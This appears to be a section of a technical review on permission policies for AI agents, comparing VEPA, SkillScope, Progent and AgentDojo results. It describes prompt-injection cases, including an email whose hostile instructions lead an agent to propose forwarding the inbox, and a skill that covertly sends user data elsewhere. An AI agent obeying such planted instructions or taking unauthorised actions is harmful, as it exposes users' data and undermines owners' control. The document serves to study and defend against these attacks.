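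Errors that lean towards approval have the opposite effect on rules that allow actions. Suppose one in five of the commands such a rule covers is dangerous. If users reject 3 per cent of the harmless commands and 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones, as in Anthropic's figures for coding agents, they will reject about 5 per cent overall. The error rate estimated from feedback will then be about 5 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. If the limit is 10 per cent, the rule will almost certainly take effect eventually, and more feedback will only narrow the estimate around the wrong figure.

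Nguyen and colleagues point out that an owner can set a stricter limit for rules that allow actions than for rules that refuse them, but this would not solve the problem. A 3 per cent limit would stop the rule in the example. It would also stop many sound rules, because users reject about 3 per cent of harmless commands anyway.

The last row of the table is closer to biased feedback, because all the false labels fell on one category of attack. VEPA still improved from 0.68 to 0.83 during that test. But only a tenth of the labels it received were false, whereas users in the example approve more than four fifths of the dangerous commands.

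Feedback would be safer if it came from reviewers who had all the relevant facts and judged a sample of actions. If each rule needs 28 cases and the cases don't overlap, a policy with 50 rules would need at least 1,400 judgements. Owners could reserve these reviews for rules that allow risky actions.

### Predicting the user's answer

Another approach is to predict the user's decision and ask only when the prediction is uncertain. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to decide which personal data a future assistant could share in situations involving health, finance and entertainment. Their predictor gives a language model the user's earlier decisions as examples and combines the model's answer with the decisions of similar users.

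The predictor was right 85.1 per cent of the time, and 94.4 per cent when limited to its highest-confidence predictions. For users with no history, it was right 66.9 per cent of the time. Decisions from one to four earlier queries improved accuracy by 10.8 per cent.

These figures measure agreement with what people said, which can differ from the intended policy. The participants often granted too much or too little, and a perfect predictor would repeat their mistakes. A predictor that draws on similar users can also spread a mistake that many of them share, as role mining does with excess permissions.

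Accuracy is an even weaker measure for coding agents, because a predictor that always answered "yes" would match 97 per cent of Claude Code users' answers. A better test would be how many of users' refusals a predictor gets right.

Past decisions may also fail to carry over to new situations. Yan cites an evaluation of Janus, a system that can turn one decision into a broader rule, in which a rule that suited one case could be wrong for a later one. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners' decisions depend on the task and its environment, and that they care whether an action can be undone. A predictor that receives only the name of the tool and the type of data would lack most of this information.

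### Repeating a task without one action

Replaying a task directly tests whether an action is necessary. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies replay to skills, which are downloadable packages of instructions and code for agents. One such skill is supposed to keep a local record of a user's work sessions and chart them. It also contains instructions to send the report to an outside recipient, along with details of the computer and the user's recent commands. If the agent did this throughout a trial period, AgentGuardian would learn it as normal behaviour.

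SkillScope looks for such actions in four steps:

1. It builds a graph of the actions in the skill's instructions and code. A language model marks actions that may go beyond the skill's stated purpose.
2. It writes test tasks that should lead the agent to each marked action, with sample files if necessary.
3. It runs each task twice in an isolated environment, once unchanged and once with the marked action removed or disabled.
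4. A language model judges whether the second run still did what the user asked. It also judges separately whether the user's request authorised the action.

An action counts as excessive if it was unnecessary or unauthorised. On 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope identified 95 of the 100 with excessive actions and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. When a language model judged necessity without the two runs, it identified 82 and wrongly flagged 25, so replay helped most with avoiding false alarms.

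The researchers also applied SkillScope to 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of them, or about one in ten. Manual checks of a sample suggested that roughly 94 per cent of these findings were right.

The verdict applies to an action in a particular task, so an excessive action doesn't necessarily mean the owner should remove the permission altogether. Sending a report to a server is correct if the user asked for that, but excessive if the user wanted a local summary. SkillScope therefore rewrites the skill so that the action runs only when the task calls for it. This cut the number of excessive actions in the test tasks from 472 to 54, and the agent could still complete every legitimate task the researchers checked. Some excessive actions remained because the new conditions are instructions to the agent's model, which didn't always follow them.

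An action can also be unnecessary for a task but still wanted. Suppose an agent backs up a database before changing it. The change would succeed without the backup, so replay may mark the backup as unnecessary, even though most owners would want it.

Removing actions one at a time can also make two alternatives both look unnecessary. If an agent looks up a customer's address in both the customer database and an old invoice, the task will still succeed if only one lookup is removed, but it will fail if both are. An owner who uses replay to trim a policy should therefore run the tests again after each removal.

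### Who may loosen the policy

Automatic changes to a policy are less risky if software may only tighten it and a person has to approve any loosening. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system on this principle. A language model writes an initial policy for each task from the user's request, then proposes updates as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. The system handles each update as follows:

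```
if A(new) ⊆ A(old):  apply automatically
otherwise:           ask for approval
```

A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy is a subset of the old one without using a language model. An update that removes ten permissions and adds one fails this check, so it requires approval.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account. These require new permissions, so the system requests approval. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the system restricts posts to that account without requesting approval. If one of the messages contains hostile instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger, they might mislead the language model into proposing to allow this,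 but the proposal would still require approval.

One reason to treat loosening the policy differently from tightening it is that wrong allows are harder to notice than wrong blocks. A second reason, specific to agents, is that their logs contain text from emails and web pages. If log-based updates could loosen the policy automatically, outsiders might be able to widen an agent's permissions by writing to it.

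VEPA does not follow this principle. It can put an "allow" rule into effect without a person's approval, and it can stop applying a "refuse" rule that feedback contradicts. An owner could combine the two systems by letting new "refuse" rules take effect automatically and sending every other change to a person.

Shi and colleagues tested several ways of handling updates on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data an agent reads:

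| Policy | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 39.9% |
| Initial policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

Automatically denying every expansion gave a rate slightly below the rate in the third row. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few decisions to make.

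These results support writing a narrow policy for each task, but they are weak evidence about the value of human consent. Approving everything reduced successful attacks to 1 per cent, so a reviewer could add almost nothing. The reviewer was also assumed to be a security-conscious person who would never allow unrestricted money transfers and would reject a malicious address. Users who approve most of the dangerous commands would do worse.

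This principle leaves some work undone. If nobody approves the expansion in the email example, the agent can read the list of tasks but can't do them. Automatic tightening adds to the problem when it removes permissions that the agent rarely needs. Suppose an agent has 20 permissions, each needed in 1 per cent of its runs, and software removes any permission that goes unused for 60 runs. Each has a 55 per cent chance of going unused (0.99⁶⁰), so the software will remove about 11 of them. Roughly one run in ten will then need a permission the agent no longer has. If the software waits for 300 runs, it will remove only about one of the 20, and about one run in a hundred will be affected.

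Each of those tasks either stops or produces a request for approval. If an owner tightens the policy aggressively, users get more requests and are more likely to approve them carelessly. The safeguard against loosening therefore depends on the owner tightening slowly enough that requests stay rare.

Zhou and Zhang suggest that an agent should first look for another way to do the task within its existing permissions, and request more only if it finds none. They also distinguish filling in a detail from expanding a permission. If the user has allowed the agent to send a report to a partner's contact person, the agent can get that person's name from a trusted directory. An instruction in a document to copy in somebody else would expand the permission, and the document cannot authorize that.

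When an agent must ask for permission, it should ask for no more than the task requires. *AC4A* describes a dashboard that shows the user which permission is still missing after a denial. This may keep users from granting too much access, as clearer error messages did for server administrators.

Comparing written policies also doesn't always show whether an agent's abilities have changed. In AC4A, two permissions may cover the same access, so removing one doesn't necessarily remove the access. Zhou and Zhang describe the reverse problem, in which a tool begins forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. The set of allowed calls is unchanged, so a comparison like Progent's would find no expansion, even though the agent can now disclose data it couldn't before.

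Progent writes a new policy for each task, so an approved expansion ends with the task, while a "don't ask again" rule stays in force until someone deletes it. Temporary approvals prevent permission creep, but users have to approve the same expansion again whenever a later task needs it. For routine, low-risk actions, a standing rule may be worth the extra exposure.
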